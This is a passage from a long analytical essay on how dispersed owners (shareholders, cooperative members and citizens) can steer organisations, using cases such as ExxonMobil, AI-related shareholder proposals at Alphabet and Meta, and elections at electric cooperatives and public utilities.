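Standing instructions could raise turnout a lot, since one decision covers many years. But ExxonMobil's programme only lets shareholders choose to vote with the board. A shareholder who usually agrees with the board but wants more disclosure about some risk cannot say so in advance. People who seldom vote also tend to be friendlier to shareholders' proposals than regular voters are, yet a programme like this may turn their missing votes into votes for management. A fairer version would let shareholders leave a standing instruction to follow somebody other than the board.

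AI could reduce the cost of voting much further, but the best-known tool so far serves a fund manager. In January 2026 JPMorgan and Wells Fargo both said their asset managers would stop relying on proxy advisers. JPMorgan built an AI platform to replace them, and Wells Fargo adapted a system from Broadridge. A platform like JPMorgan's can read thousands of company filings at little cost, which addresses part of Bebchuk and Hirst's complaint. But it still applies the manager's policy, and savers cannot instruct it.

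An AI agent that worked for the saver could ask about her views, read every ballot and vote accordingly. C would fall nearly to zero, so it would matter little that p was tiny. The main obstacles are practical. Brokers do not have to connect their customers' accounts to outside voting platforms, and retail shareholders must instruct their brokers on each item. The agent would also add a new intermediary. If a million savers asked only for "sensible" votes, the agent's developer would decide what was sensible for all of them. That would be especially awkward if an agent built on Gemini voted on proposals about Gemini at Alphabet's annual meeting.

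### Pressure on proxy advisers

Proposals tend to win far more votes when proxy advisers support them. In 2026, social proposals won an average of 34 per cent of the vote when ISS supported them and 10 per cent when it opposed them, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). For governance proposals the figures were 41 and 17 per cent. ISS may partly be predicting what its clients would do anyway. But in an early version of their study, Brav and colleagues found that opposition from ISS went with a 35-point drop in support among the three largest index managers and only a 5-point drop among retail shareholders, who mostly do not see its advice.

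American officials have put the advisers under heavy pressure since 2025. In a December 2025 executive order, the president directed federal agencies to review the advisers' influence, and the Federal Trade Commission opened investigations into whether the two firms' dominance harms competition. Florida and Texas sued the firms, partly over the weight they give to environmental and social issues. The advisers have won some court rulings, including one in 2025 that limited federal regulators' power over them.

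The proxy advisers Glass Lewis and ISS are nevertheless changing their business. In 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its single house recommendation with four perspectives, one of which is aligned with management. ISS has begun to sell research without a recommendation.

The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis were useful to anyone trying to organise dispersed owners, though savers never chose them and may not miss them. A small campaigner who persuaded ISS could reach hundreds of institutions at once. Now the same campaigner may have to persuade each institution separately, or influence the software it uses to decide its votes.

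### The regulator's retreat

Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal in an American company's own voting papers. This means they do not have to pay to contact the other owners. Most such proposals are only advisory. A company can leave out a proposal on several grounds, for example because it concerns ordinary business. For decades, companies asked SEC staff whether they agreed that a proposal could be left out before omitting it.

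In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging most of these requests. Tonello (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, found that 64 per cent of proposals filed at large and medium-sized companies in the first half of 2026 went to a vote, slightly more than in 2025, although many people had expected companies to exclude far more proposals. A company that excluded a proposal without the staff's approval risked a lawsuit. Shareholders filed six, and one court ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to put a proposal about deforestation on its ballot.

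Amazon made more use of the change. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

On September 16, 2026, the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the rule. Under its proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's own documents would determine what shareholders can propose. ESG Dive reports that investors had already petitioned against abolition, calling proposals one of the few means by which "dispersed owners can hold management to account". Microsoft has agreed to keep its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve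 shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). At a company without such a commitment, a shareholder might have to pay for a separate campaign to put a question to the other owners.

### What shareholders have asked about AI

Tonello counts 24 proposals about AI at American companies in the first half of 2026, up from 19 in 2024. Fifteen went to a vote and none passed. Proposals about AI's use of energy, water and data got the most support, averaging 10 to 22 per cent depending on the subject. Proposals for new oversight bodies or broad principles generally got 0 to 4 per cent, if they reached a vote at all.

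The early votes were closer. At Apple's meeting in February 2024, more than a third of the votes supported a trade union's proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and the ethical guidelines it followed. In December 2024, more than a third of Microsoft's voters supported a report on how the company obtained its AI training data. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) describes shareholder votes at both companies that year on reports about misinformation from generative AI.

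Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta then fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. In 2025 Apple's shareholders rejected a proposed report on AI training data, and Alphabet's shareholders rejected three proposed studies of the risks of AI to free speech, public welfare and human rights, as Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports. Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals that year, including one on the company's AI practices, according to GeekWire.

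Some of the figures are low because founders hold shares with extra votes. At the 2026 meetings, Alphabet's two founders had about 53 per cent of its votes and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had about 61 per cent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates the results without the ten-vote shares that the founders and other insiders hold. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by corpgov, does the same for Meta without Zuckerberg's shares. The table shows these estimates beside two votes at companies that have no shares with extra votes.

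| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour | Estimate without founder or insider shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Add AI to the audit committee's duties | 3.7% | 11.5% |
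| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta 2026 | Proposal on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% | – |
| Microsoft 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Over 26% | – |

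The estimates assume that the founders and insiders cast all their votes with the board, so they show roughly the highest support the other shareholders could have given. Even so, none of the AI proposals would have passed. By contrast, the proposals to abolish the extra votes would have won about 96 per cent at Alphabet and 85 per cent at Meta. Founders' shares protect the founders' control, but on AI the other voters mostly agreed with the board too. Institutions held most of those votes, so we cannot tell from them what savers think.

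The proposals also asked only for reports and board oversight, not for changes to a model's answers. Even if all of them had passed, Gemini's treatment of medical questions would not have changed. The requests were probably this limited in part because a company can exclude proposals about its ordinary business.

The companies usually replied that they already disclosed enough. Alphabet did create a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to vote against the proposal on its audit committee. It is hard to know whether shareholders' interest in AI prompted the new committee. Votes can also understate the effect of proposals, because shareholders often withdraw a proposal after the company agrees to part of it. They withdrew five of the 24 AI proposals in 2026.

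Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the misuse of its AI and cloud services on December 8, 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the shareholders behind the proposal now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before. In September 2025, before the first vote, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after newspaper reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians.

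### The vote that changed ExxonMobil's board

Small shareholders have occasionally won seats on a company's board. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the company's twelve-member board. ExxonMobil had lost $22 billion the year before. Engine No. 1 argued that the company had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Large public pension funds supported the campaign, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for at least some of its candidates.

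Rockefeller needed 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana and a famous name to win his campaign in 1929. Engine No. 1 could succeed with a much smaller stake because intermediaries now hold so many of the votes. It had to convince only a few dozen institutions and the proxy advisers, rather than millions of small shareholders. Intermediaries may represent savers' wishes poorly, but they make it possible to organise a majority.

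Engine No. 1 also asked shareholders to elect directors rather than request a report, so the vote was binding. Still, shareholders who had voted for a rapid move away from oil did not get one. In 2022 ExxonMobil announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but in 2023 it agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, and in 2024 it sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off its ballot.

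The same tactic cannot work at Alphabet or Meta while the founders hold most of the votes. It could work at Amazon, Apple or Microsoft, but a campaigner would need to persuade institutions, usually with an argument about money. Institutions might back a campaigner who argued that the assistant refuses too often and is losing customers, but probably not one who argued that adults deserve straight answers. Contests still succeed when the case is financial. Crozier and colleagues found only one that had reached a vote at an American company worth more than $250 million by June 2026, and the challenger won. Most companies now settle before a vote and give the challenger board seats.

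### Whether silence means consent

One reply is that shareholders who do not vote are content, and would vote against management or sell if they were not. There is some evidence for this. Brav and colleagues found that retail shareholders vote more when a company is doing badly, and that those who have voted against management are more likely to sell afterwards. A shareholder whose investment is doing well may reasonably leave the details to the board.

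But contentment cannot fully explain why shareholders don't vote. When companies stopped sending voting papers, nearly half of the affected shareholders who had voted by post or telephone stopped voting, though they had not become happier with management. The same study found that people who rarely vote are less deferential when they do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if not voting meant approval.

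Selling shares is a better way to escape a bad investment than to change an AI model. A sale lowers the share price slightly at most, and the company cannot tell whether the seller disliked its chatbot or needed the money. The buyer may also care less about the issue than the seller did, as in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift. A saver in an index fund cannot sell Alphabet alone. She would have to leave the fund, which also holds hundreds of companies she has no complaint about.

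## What members of cooperatives steer

A member of a large cooperative is in some ways better placed to steer what she owns than a saver with an index fund. She casts her own vote, which counts as much as any other member's, and because she buys what the cooperative sells, she can judge it without reading its accounts. If dispersed owners can steer any organization, they should be able to steer a cooperative.

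Most members of large cooperatives don't vote, and boards have often written election rules in their own favour. Members have still occasionally got their way, once with a turnout that was probably below 1 per cent. Much of the detailed evidence comes from American electric cooperatives, which rural people began to set up in the 1930s because commercial utilities would not run power lines to them.

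### From nomination to vote

Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, in Virginia, is one of the largest electric cooperatives in the United States. Its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) divide its territory into nine regions. Each region has one director, who must live there, but members everywhere vote on every seat. Directors serve three-year terms and three seats come up each year, so members need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. A candidate must collect 25 signatures, submit them 100 days before the annual meeting and undergo criminal and financial checks. Nobody can make a nomination at the meeting.

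Members can vote at the meeting or fill in a proxy form beforehand. In 2025 the cooperative sent out the forms in July, and anyone voting live at the online meeting had to register during five days in August, according to Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *2025 Director Elections Open* (2025). A quorum is 2.5 per cent of members, counting proxies. Unlike shareholders in most Delaware companies, members can dismiss a director only for cause, and only after 500 people from the director's region have signed a petition.

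Berner and Liang (2025), in *2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative*, surveyed 436 American cooperatives. Of the 387 that elect a board, two-thirds have a nominating committee, which the board usually appoints. Fewer than 30 per cent of these committees are responsible for finding enough candidates for a contested election. Over half of the cooperatives with elected boards had held no contested election in three years.

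The rules in La Plata Electric Association's *Vote Online for Your Board Representative* (2025) make it easier to challenge incumbents. At this Colorado cooperative, 15 signatures put a candidate on the ballot, the board may not take sides, and candidates can obtain a list of members. Even so, the cooperative cancelled its 2022 election because no challenger applied.

### How many members vote

*Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (Institute for Local Self-Reliance, 2016) gives the broadest figures on voter turnout at electric cooperatives, using US Department of Agriculture data for 2006 to 2011. At more than 70 per cent of the cooperatives, fewer than 10 per cent of members voted. Turnout averaged 4 per cent at Roanoke Electric Cooperative in North Carolina and 31 per cent at Kauai Island Utility Cooperative in Hawaii, one of the highest rates in the country. Cooperatives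 around cities tended to have the lowest turnout, often below 5 per cent, and many of their customers don't know they are members.

Very high turnout can be a worse sign than low turnout, because it may include votes that the board cast for members. One cooperative in Missouri regularly reported turnout above 90 per cent. A committee of its board could vote in the name of any member who did not return a ballot and had let a director vote for her in the past.

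These data are about fifteen years old, but newer figures look similar. Berner and Liang found average turnout of 8 to 11 per cent at consumer cooperatives, including food shops and credit unions. Only 12 per cent of the cooperatives they approached replied, and the better-run ones may have been more willing to reply. In Southern Maryland, more than 8,300 people voted in 2025 at an electric cooperative with 170,000 connections, up from 7,400 the year before, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Over 8300 vote in SMECO election* (2025). Boone Power in Indiana reached a record turnout of just over 13 per cent, according to Indiana Connection's *Annual director election* (2025). Boone Power gave every voter $10 off their next electricity bill, far more than one vote among thousands is normally worth to the voter.

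### Online voting and quorums

Delaware Electric Cooperative introduced online voting during the pandemic. Roth's *Incumbents win in Delaware Electric Cooperative election* (2021) reports that the number of votes rose from 659 in 2019 to 4,266 in 2021, which was still only 4.57 per cent of the 93,363 members. Fourteen people stood for six seats, and the incumbents kept all six. One incumbent won with 46.9 per cent of the vote against three challengers.

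The results were more encouraging at NineStar Connect, in Indiana. According to *Grassroots Democracies?*, a paper on cooperative and public power in the United States, about 1,700 of its 17,000 members voted in 2021, three times the previous record, after it allowed two weeks of early and online voting. Four new directors joined the board. NineStar sends members a statement in each candidate's own words and records a short speech by each. Online voting brought in more voters at both cooperatives, but challengers may also need a way to reach them.

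A quorum rule can prevent an election. At Black Warrior Electric in Alabama, the members could elect directors only if 5 per cent of them, about 1,280 people, took part in the annual meeting. Too few ever did, so the directors reappointed themselves for more than sixty years. In 2016 the board held the meeting on a weekday morning, when many members were at work. Some members sued, and in 2017 new bylaws let the board accept postal ballots and count them towards the quorum. After decades in which the members had looked indifferent, about 3,000 people voted by post that November, more than twice the number required.

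### Blank proxies

Rappahannock's board controlled elections more directly. *Grassroots Democracies?* describes how the cooperative entered members who returned a proxy form into a raffle for prizes such as an iPad. If a member returned the form without choosing anybody, the board cast that vote itself. In 2016, 2017 and 2019, the board used its proxies to swing elections to the candidates it preferred.

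It did so again in 2021. Roddy Mitchell got 3,613 votes from members, more than twice as many as anyone else, but the board gave its 6,049 proxies to Eric Paulson, who won. *Grassroots Democracies?* places Paulson third among members, while Virginia Places' *Rappahannock Electric Cooperative* places him fourth of five. Either way, he got at most about 1,800 votes from members, so the board supplied more than three-quarters of his total.

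Signing a form to enter a raffle is poor evidence of support for a candidate, though some of the people who left the form blank were presumably happy for the board to choose. A challenger could win only by leading among the other votes by more than the number of proxies the board held.

Three members tried to change this in 2018. They proposed counting blank forms as abstentions, requiring the board to publish how each director had voted on the use of proxies, and telling members what directors earned. The board refused to put the proposals to a vote, and the members sued. Virginia's law on these cooperatives lets the board "adopt and amend" bylaws and lets members "alter or repeal" them. In *Seth G. Heald, et al. v. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative* (Malveaux, 2024), the state's Court of Appeals held that members therefore cannot create new rules. Members could vote on disclosing directors'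 pay because that proposal only altered an existing rule, but not on treating blank forms as abstentions, which would be a new one.

The court also held that members needed only a simple majority to change a bylaw, not the two-thirds that the board had required. Six weeks later the board adopted new bylaws that accepted the simple majority but raised the number of signatures needed for a member petition from 500 to 2.5 per cent of the membership. The cooperative has more than 170,000 members, according to *Grassroots Democracies?*, so a petition now needs over 4,000 signatures. Each of the nine regions must supply at least a ninth of that minimum. A petition to treat blank forms as abstentions would presumably fail no matter how many people signed it.

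Only 20 per cent of the cooperatives with elected boards in Berner and Liang's survey allow proxy voting. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative still does. In 2025, more than 17,000 of its members voted by proxy and three incumbents kept their seats, according to its *Annual meeting & director elections*.

### La Plata leaves its supplier

La Plata has about 37,700 members, nearly as many as the invented cooperative with the AI assistant, and depended on an outside supplier in much the same way. Its contract required it to buy at least 95 per cent of its power from Tri-State, a wholesale cooperative, until 2050. La Plata objected that people in the area wanted to produce more solar energy than the other 5 per cent allowed. After years of negotiation, the board voted 9 to 3 in March 2024 to leave, The Durango Herald reported. The exit would take effect in April 2026 and cost $209 million, according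 to Pagosa Daily Post's *LPEA Will Continue to Get Power from Tri-State After 2026 Exit*.

The board made the decision, and members could influence it only by electing directors, a third of whom come up for election each year. In 2024, members returned 3,209 of the 18,479 ballots the cooperative mailed, about 17 per cent, according to La Plata Electric Association's *2024 Draft Annual Meeting Minutes* (2024). Dusty Mars, an engineer and farmer, lost in his district by 990 votes to 466.

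The contract was the central issue in the May 2025 election. Turnout rose to 25 per cent, which the cooperative attributed to its new online voting. Mars stood again, endorsed by Common Sense LPEA, a group that opposed the exit, and unseated a two-term incumbent with 59 per cent of the vote. Another candidate endorsed by the group won a second rural district with 67 per cent. Two incumbents who strongly supported leaving kept their seats. One won 73 per cent in a district that includes much of Durango, the main town, and the other won 51 per cent. The Durango Herald saw a divide between town and country in the results.

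La Plata left on schedule. The members can't be given full credit for the decision, because the board had committed itself a year before the big vote, which filled only four of the twelve seats. But members knew which candidates supported the exit and which opposed it, and their disagreement was recognisable on the board. Turnout slipped to 21 per cent in 2026, after the exit. That year John Purser, who told The Durango Herald that he wanted the cooperative to be "as dull as turning on the light switch", beat an incumbent by 68 votes after three earlier defeats.

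### A rejected slate at REI

REI, an American retailer of outdoor equipment, has more than 20 million members. In 2025 its board nominated three people for three seats. The workers' union had put forward two candidates and collected over 10,000 signatures for them, but REI left both off the ballot, according to Co-op News' *REI members reject all three board candidates in election*. The union then urged members to vote against the board's nominees, and all three lost.

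According to the union's page, *Join Us In Our Fight to Hold REI Accountable* (2025), more than 115,000 members voted, probably the highest turnout ever. If that figure is right, about half of one per cent of members took part. That was enough to defeat REI's nominees because they needed members' approval even without opponents, and the board had no blank votes to fill in itself.

REI's members stopped three people from joining the board but did not gain the power to name anyone in their place. Members could once petition to put a candidate on the ballot, but now only the board can nominate, as Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI Co-op Members Back Workers, Reject Board-Imposed Candidate Slate* explains. REI (2025) defends its selection process by arguing that directors need experience running businesses of similar size. New directors joined in 2026, including Chuck Sams, a former head of the National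 Park Service, according to Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor's *REI Co-op Adds Board Members and Shares Union Talk Update*.

### Decisions that never reached the members

Rappahannock's bylaws strongly protect members against a sale. The board may not sell a substantial part of the cooperative to an outsider unless two-thirds of all members agree, not just two-thirds of those who vote, and nobody may cast more than ten proxies. However, the board can mortgage all of the cooperative's property without their approval.

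The members of Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian retailer, lost their say over its sale because its debts had put creditors' claims ahead of their votes. The co-op had more than five million members and had been losing money even before the pandemic closed its shops. In September 2020 its board announced a sale to Kingswood Capital Management, an American investment firm. Members would normally have had to approve the sale of the whole business, but Canada's insolvency law lets a court authorise a sale without the owners' consent. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the deal, and a group of members asked the court for more time to find an alternative. The board argued that the sale would save most of the shops and jobs, and it may well have been right. The judge approved the sale less than three weeks after the announcement.

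Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, was financially healthy when it agreed in March 2024 to buy the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion. A building society belongs to its savers and borrowers, and Nationwide had about 16 million of them. The law did not require a vote of these members, and the board did not hold one, although thousands petitioned for it. Virgin Money's shareholders did get a vote, because they were selling. Nationwide's members could have voted the directors out at the annual meeting that July but re-elected them by large majorities. Nationwide's ballots have also offered a single box for voting with the board on everything, rather like ExxonMobil's standing instruction.

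The purchase may have been good for the members. In 2025 Nationwide paid more than 12 million of them £50 each, partly to thank them after the deal. But the re-elections do not show that members wanted the purchase, because a member who opposed it might still have wanted to keep the directors.

### Elected directors who could not check the managers

The UK's Co-operative Group, which runs food shops and funeral homes, nearly collapsed even though it had elections at every level. In 2013 its bank turned out to need another £1.5 billion of capital, largely because of bad property loans the bank had acquired when it took over a building society in 2009. The Group lost about £2.5 billion in 2013 and gave up control of the bank.

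Paul Myners, a former government minister and City executive, published a review of how the Group was run in May 2014. The Group had about eight million members. Those who voted elected area committees, which elected regional boards, which supplied most of the directors. A small circle of active members rose through these elections, and few had the experience to question a large takeover. Myners thought the board had failed badly at overseeing managers. He proposed a smaller board of people with experience of big businesses, a separate elected council of members to hold the board to account, and direct votes for ordinary members. The Group adopted a modified version of his proposals later that year.

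Elections chose directors who were closer to the members than to the managers but did not understand what the managers were doing. This is the strongest argument for letting boards screen candidates, as REI does. Myners proposed putting the experts and the members' representatives in separate bodies. That seems better than screening alone, because a board that decides who is qualified can also exclude its critics.

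### Worker cooperatives

Berner and Liang found turnout of 81 to 84 per cent in worker cooperatives, about eight times the rate in consumer cooperatives. Much of the gap must come from the difference in size. The median worker cooperative in the survey had 7 members, while the median consumer cooperative had 8,900. In 63 per cent of the worker cooperatives, every member sits on the board. If seven members are each equally likely to vote either way, any given member's vote decides the result nearly a third of the time.

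Mondragon, a federation of about 80 cooperatives based in Spain's Basque Country, is a better test because some of its cooperatives are large companies. Each worker-member has one vote in their cooperative's general assembly, which elects a governing council. Members typically invest a substantial sum when they join, and on average the highest-paid manager earns only about six times as much as the lowest-paid member. Members also see every day how the business is doing. Hansmann would expect owners to agree under these conditions.

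In December 2022 the members of two of the largest cooperatives, the lift maker Orona and the industrial group Ulma, voted to leave the federation, with more than 70 per cent in favour at each. La Plata's board made a similar decision without asking its members directly. The leaders of Orona and Ulma had proposed leaving, so the votes do not show that members would have overruled them.

Shared interests and good information also don't guarantee good decisions. Fagor, the appliance maker from which Mondragon grew, went bankrupt in 2013, and many members lost money they had lent it. Many workers in Mondragon's businesses, especially abroad, are not members and cannot vote.

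### What separates the cases

Members of New Hampshire Electric Co-op nearly gave their board an instruction in 2020, when they voted on a petition to add broadband access to the cooperative's official purpose. The board opposed it. Members voted 4,599 to 2,539 in favor, about 160 votes short of the required two-thirds. But supporters won or kept three board seats in the same election, according to NHPR's *N.H. Electric Co-op Rejects Broadband Bylaw Change, But Efforts May Continue*. The cooperative has since set up a subsidiary that provides broadband.

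The table compares this with the other disputes.

| Dispute | What members could vote on | Organised opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Plata, 2025 | A third of the board | Candidates for and against the exit | Two seats for each side; the exit went ahead |
| REI, 2025 | The board's three nominees | Union campaign, but no rivals on the ballot | Members rejected all three |
| New Hampshire, 2020 | The bylaw and some board seats | Petition and candidates | The bylaw failed; its supporters won or kept three seats |
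| Rappahannock, 2021 | Board seats, alongside the board's proxies | Rival candidates | The board's choice beat the members' favourite |
| Mountain Equipment Co-op, 2020 | Nothing | Petition and court case | The sale went ahead |
| Nationwide, 2024 | Directors, but not the purchase | Petition | The purchase went ahead |

Turnout explains little of this. Members did best at REI, even though hardly any of them voted, because their ballot could bind the board. The campaign to save Mountain Equipment Co-op had no ballot to win, although it collected roughly as many signatures as the number of votes counted by REI's union.

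Members also need somebody to organise them. Nine candidates stood at La Plata in 2025, and few people would read nine statements about power contracts. An endorsement from a known group reduced the choice to leaving or staying. Newspapers helped members in a similar way at Tri-County Electric in South Carolina, where a 2018 report showed that part-time directors had each collected at least $45,000 in a year. Members could judge that pay without knowing anything about electricity. They voted the directors out that summer, even though six of the directors' relatives sat on the nine-member nominating committee.

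High stakes help members steer a cooperative mainly when members can see those stakes. Randy Wilson, who ran for the board of Jackson Energy in Kentucky in 2009, told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that people he met cared only about "that damned electric bill". Nationwide's purchase involved far more money, but no member could see her share of the risk on a statement.

Shared interests matter less for voter turnout than one might expect. Disagreement among members at La Plata seems to have led many of them to vote, but it also gave them a divided board. Members with similar interests are more likely to steer a cooperative in one direction, but not necessarily more likely to vote.

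By these standards, the dispute over the assistant's answers about medicines would probably not draw many voters. It is easy to put as a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't raise anyone's monthly bill, and no group exists to campaign on it. A proposal to replace the model's supplier at a stated price would be more likely to draw voters.

### Whether low turnout matters

Defenders of cooperatives point out that people rarely vote on a service that works. Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's board, told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that turnout jumps when prices are too high or an issue is contentious. Turnout there has ranged from the low 20s to 43 per cent. On this view, members who don't vote would do so if they were unhappy, and directors behave well because they know it. But TenBruggencate also listed frustration and a lack of understanding as possible reasons for not voting.

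Some evidence supports the defence. Roanoke averaged 4 per cent turnout, yet it lent members money for insulation and efficient heating, built a broadband network and helped Black farmers keep their land. Most of its directors are Black, as are most of its customers. At Jackson Energy, Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151, partly because the cooperative had handed out hundreds of proxies to people at the meeting. The following year, the cooperative piloted his main proposal, loans for energy efficiency that customers repay through their bills. Surveys of American utility customers have generally found that cooperatives' customers are at least as satisfied as those of commercial utilities. The high marks for member satisfaction in Berner and Liang's survey are weaker evidence, since about three-quarters of those who completed it alone were chief executives.

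But turnout also stays low when something is badly wrong. From 1976 to 2007, a committee picked by the board of Pedernales Electric in Texas, the largest electric cooperative in the country, controlled who could run for the board. The general manager earned $1.4 million in 2007, and the board's president later admitted that he knew little about the business. Members began to revolt early that year after newspaper reports and lawsuits, but every director up for re-election that summer still won. The president and the general manager announced they were leaving only after prosecutors and state legislators began to investigate. A court later convicted the manager of fraud.

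Whether low turnout signals contentment therefore depends on whether dissatisfied members had a way to act. La Plata's members were probably content when its 2022 election was cancelled, because 15 signatures would have forced a contest, and challengers did appear once the contract divided people. At Pedernales, however, a challenger whom the board's committee disliked could not get on the ballot.

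## Public utilities, public funds and a public stake in AI companies

Nebraskans own their electricity supply. Theirs is the only American state where public bodies and cooperatives supply every home and business. A resident does not choose her stake and cannot sell it. Unless she moves away, she depends on the people who run the utility and on whoever chooses them.

### Elected boards

Nebraskans elect the directors of their public power districts on the same ballot as governors and presidents. Turnout is therefore much higher than at electric cooperatives, though many people who came to vote in other races have probably given the power district candidates little thought.

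The elections have still changed policy. Candidates who favoured cleaner energy won several seats on the board of the Omaha Public Power District in 2016 and 2018. In 2019 the board adopted a goal of net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, and the Nebraska Public Power District, which serves much of the rest of this conservative state, adopted a similar goal in 2021. Closing power plants has proved harder. The Omaha board meant to stop burning coal at its North Omaha plant in 2023 but postponed the change because the replacement gas plants weren't ready. In October 2025 the state's attorney general sued to prevent the change.

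A 1989 vote in Sacramento, California, was very close to an order from voters to their utility. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which has an elected board, owned Rancho Seco, a nuclear plant that had run badly and expensively for years. In 1988 voters narrowly let the plant keep running for a trial period. In June 1989 about 53 per cent voted to close it, and the utility began shutting it down the next day.

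The question suited a ballot because it had two answers, everyone could see the plant's effect on bills, and nobody could dispute afterwards whether the reactor had been shut down. A public vote on how an AI system should discuss medicine doses would leave the system's engineers with much more to interpret.

### Votes by the acre

The Salt River Project, which supplies water and electricity around Phoenix, Arizona, allocates most of its votes according to land ownership. Local landowners founded it in 1903 and pledged their land as security for a federal loan to build a dam. Its elected board now sets electricity prices for about 1.1 million customers, while a state commission sets prices for the nearby commercial utility, according to Axios' *Turning Point Action turns focus to SRP board election* (2025).

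In most Salt River Project races, a landowner has one vote per acre and a fraction of a vote for less than an acre. A family with a fifth of an acre has 0.2 votes, so a 100-acre farm can outvote 499 such families. Tenants have no vote. Vote totals can therefore include fractions. In the project's *2026 Unofficial District Election Results Summary* (2026), the leading candidate for the council in District 8 has 912.11 votes. The US Supreme Court allowed this system by five votes to four in Ball v. James (1981). The majority reasoned that the district existed mainly to deliver water to landowners, although electricity already brought in most of its revenue.

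The April 2026 election was unusually fierce. Electricity bills were rising, residents were angry about data centres, and the conservative group Turning Point Action campaigned for a business-backed slate against supporters of renewable energy. A record 36,000 people voted, nearly five times as many as in 2024 (Plautz, *Turning Point turbocharged this Arizona utility race*, 2026). Turning Point's spending seems to have brought out its opponents too. The clean-energy slate won five of the seven contested seats on the power board and gained a majority (Axios, *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election*, 2026).

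A few seats represent the whole territory and give each landowner one vote. Not Our Water's *Acres flipped the only races Clean Energy lost* (2026), a page from a campaign for equal votes, reports that clean-energy candidates won both such races by roughly two to one but lost the presidency and vice-presidency, where votes were weighted by acreage. The races had different candidates, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference. AP (2026) expected that the two sides would have to compromise on prices and on the choice between gas and renewable energy.

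Weighting votes by land therefore weakened the householders' side but did not leave it powerless. Turnout had a large effect, even though the 36,000 voters equalled only about 3 per cent of the number of customers.

### A board that the president appoints

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that supplies power to about 10 million people in seven states. The president nominates its nine directors, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them. Residents of the Tennessee Valley do not elect the board.

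In August 2020 President Trump dismissed the chairman and another director of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) because it was moving technology jobs to contractors that used foreign workers. TVA soon dropped the plan. Between March and June 2025 he dismissed three more directors, after Tennessee's two senators had complained that the board was too slow to build new nuclear reactors. Only three directors remained, two short of a quorum, so the board could not adopt major new policies for the rest of the year. The Senate confirmed four new directors in December. In February 2026 the board voted to keep running two coal plants that TVA had planned to close.

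The president got results much faster than voters in Omaha did. But it is hard to call this steering by the owners, because most people who elect a president live outside the Tennessee Valley, and few of its residents choose a president for his views on the Kingston coal plant.

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate studied this problem in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003). When a politician appoints utility regulators, voters must judge electricity prices and everything else the politician does with a single vote. Electricity seldom decides that vote, so the politician can please the industry with little risk of losing office. When voters elect regulators separately, candidates have to compete on electricity. Besley and Coate compared American states over several decades and found that households paid less for electricity where regulators were elected. The regulators they studied oversee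 commercial companies rather than run utilities, but the reasoning applies equally to a utility's board.

### Whether public ownership lowers prices

*Water Pricing and Affordability in the US* (Xue Zhang, Mildred Warner and colleagues, 2022) compared the 500 largest community water systems in the United States. Private systems charged a household about $144 a year more than public ones. They still had higher prices after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as water source and state regulation. One of the researchers works for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against private water companies, so the result deserves some caution.

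The evidence on electricity is more mixed. John Kwoka's *The Comparative Advantage of Public Ownership* (2005) compared the costs of more than 500 American utilities in 1989. Public utilities delivered power to customers more cheaply, but commercial ones generated it more cheaply.

Neither study shows that citizens directed the utilities. Public utilities pay less tax, can borrow at lower rates, and have no shareholders to pay. Their directors also know without a vote that customers want low bills. Public ownership seems to work fairly well when nearly all the owners want the same thing, as Hansmann would predict, but we can learn little from this about a dispute such as the one over medicine doses.

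### How Norway's parliament steers a fund

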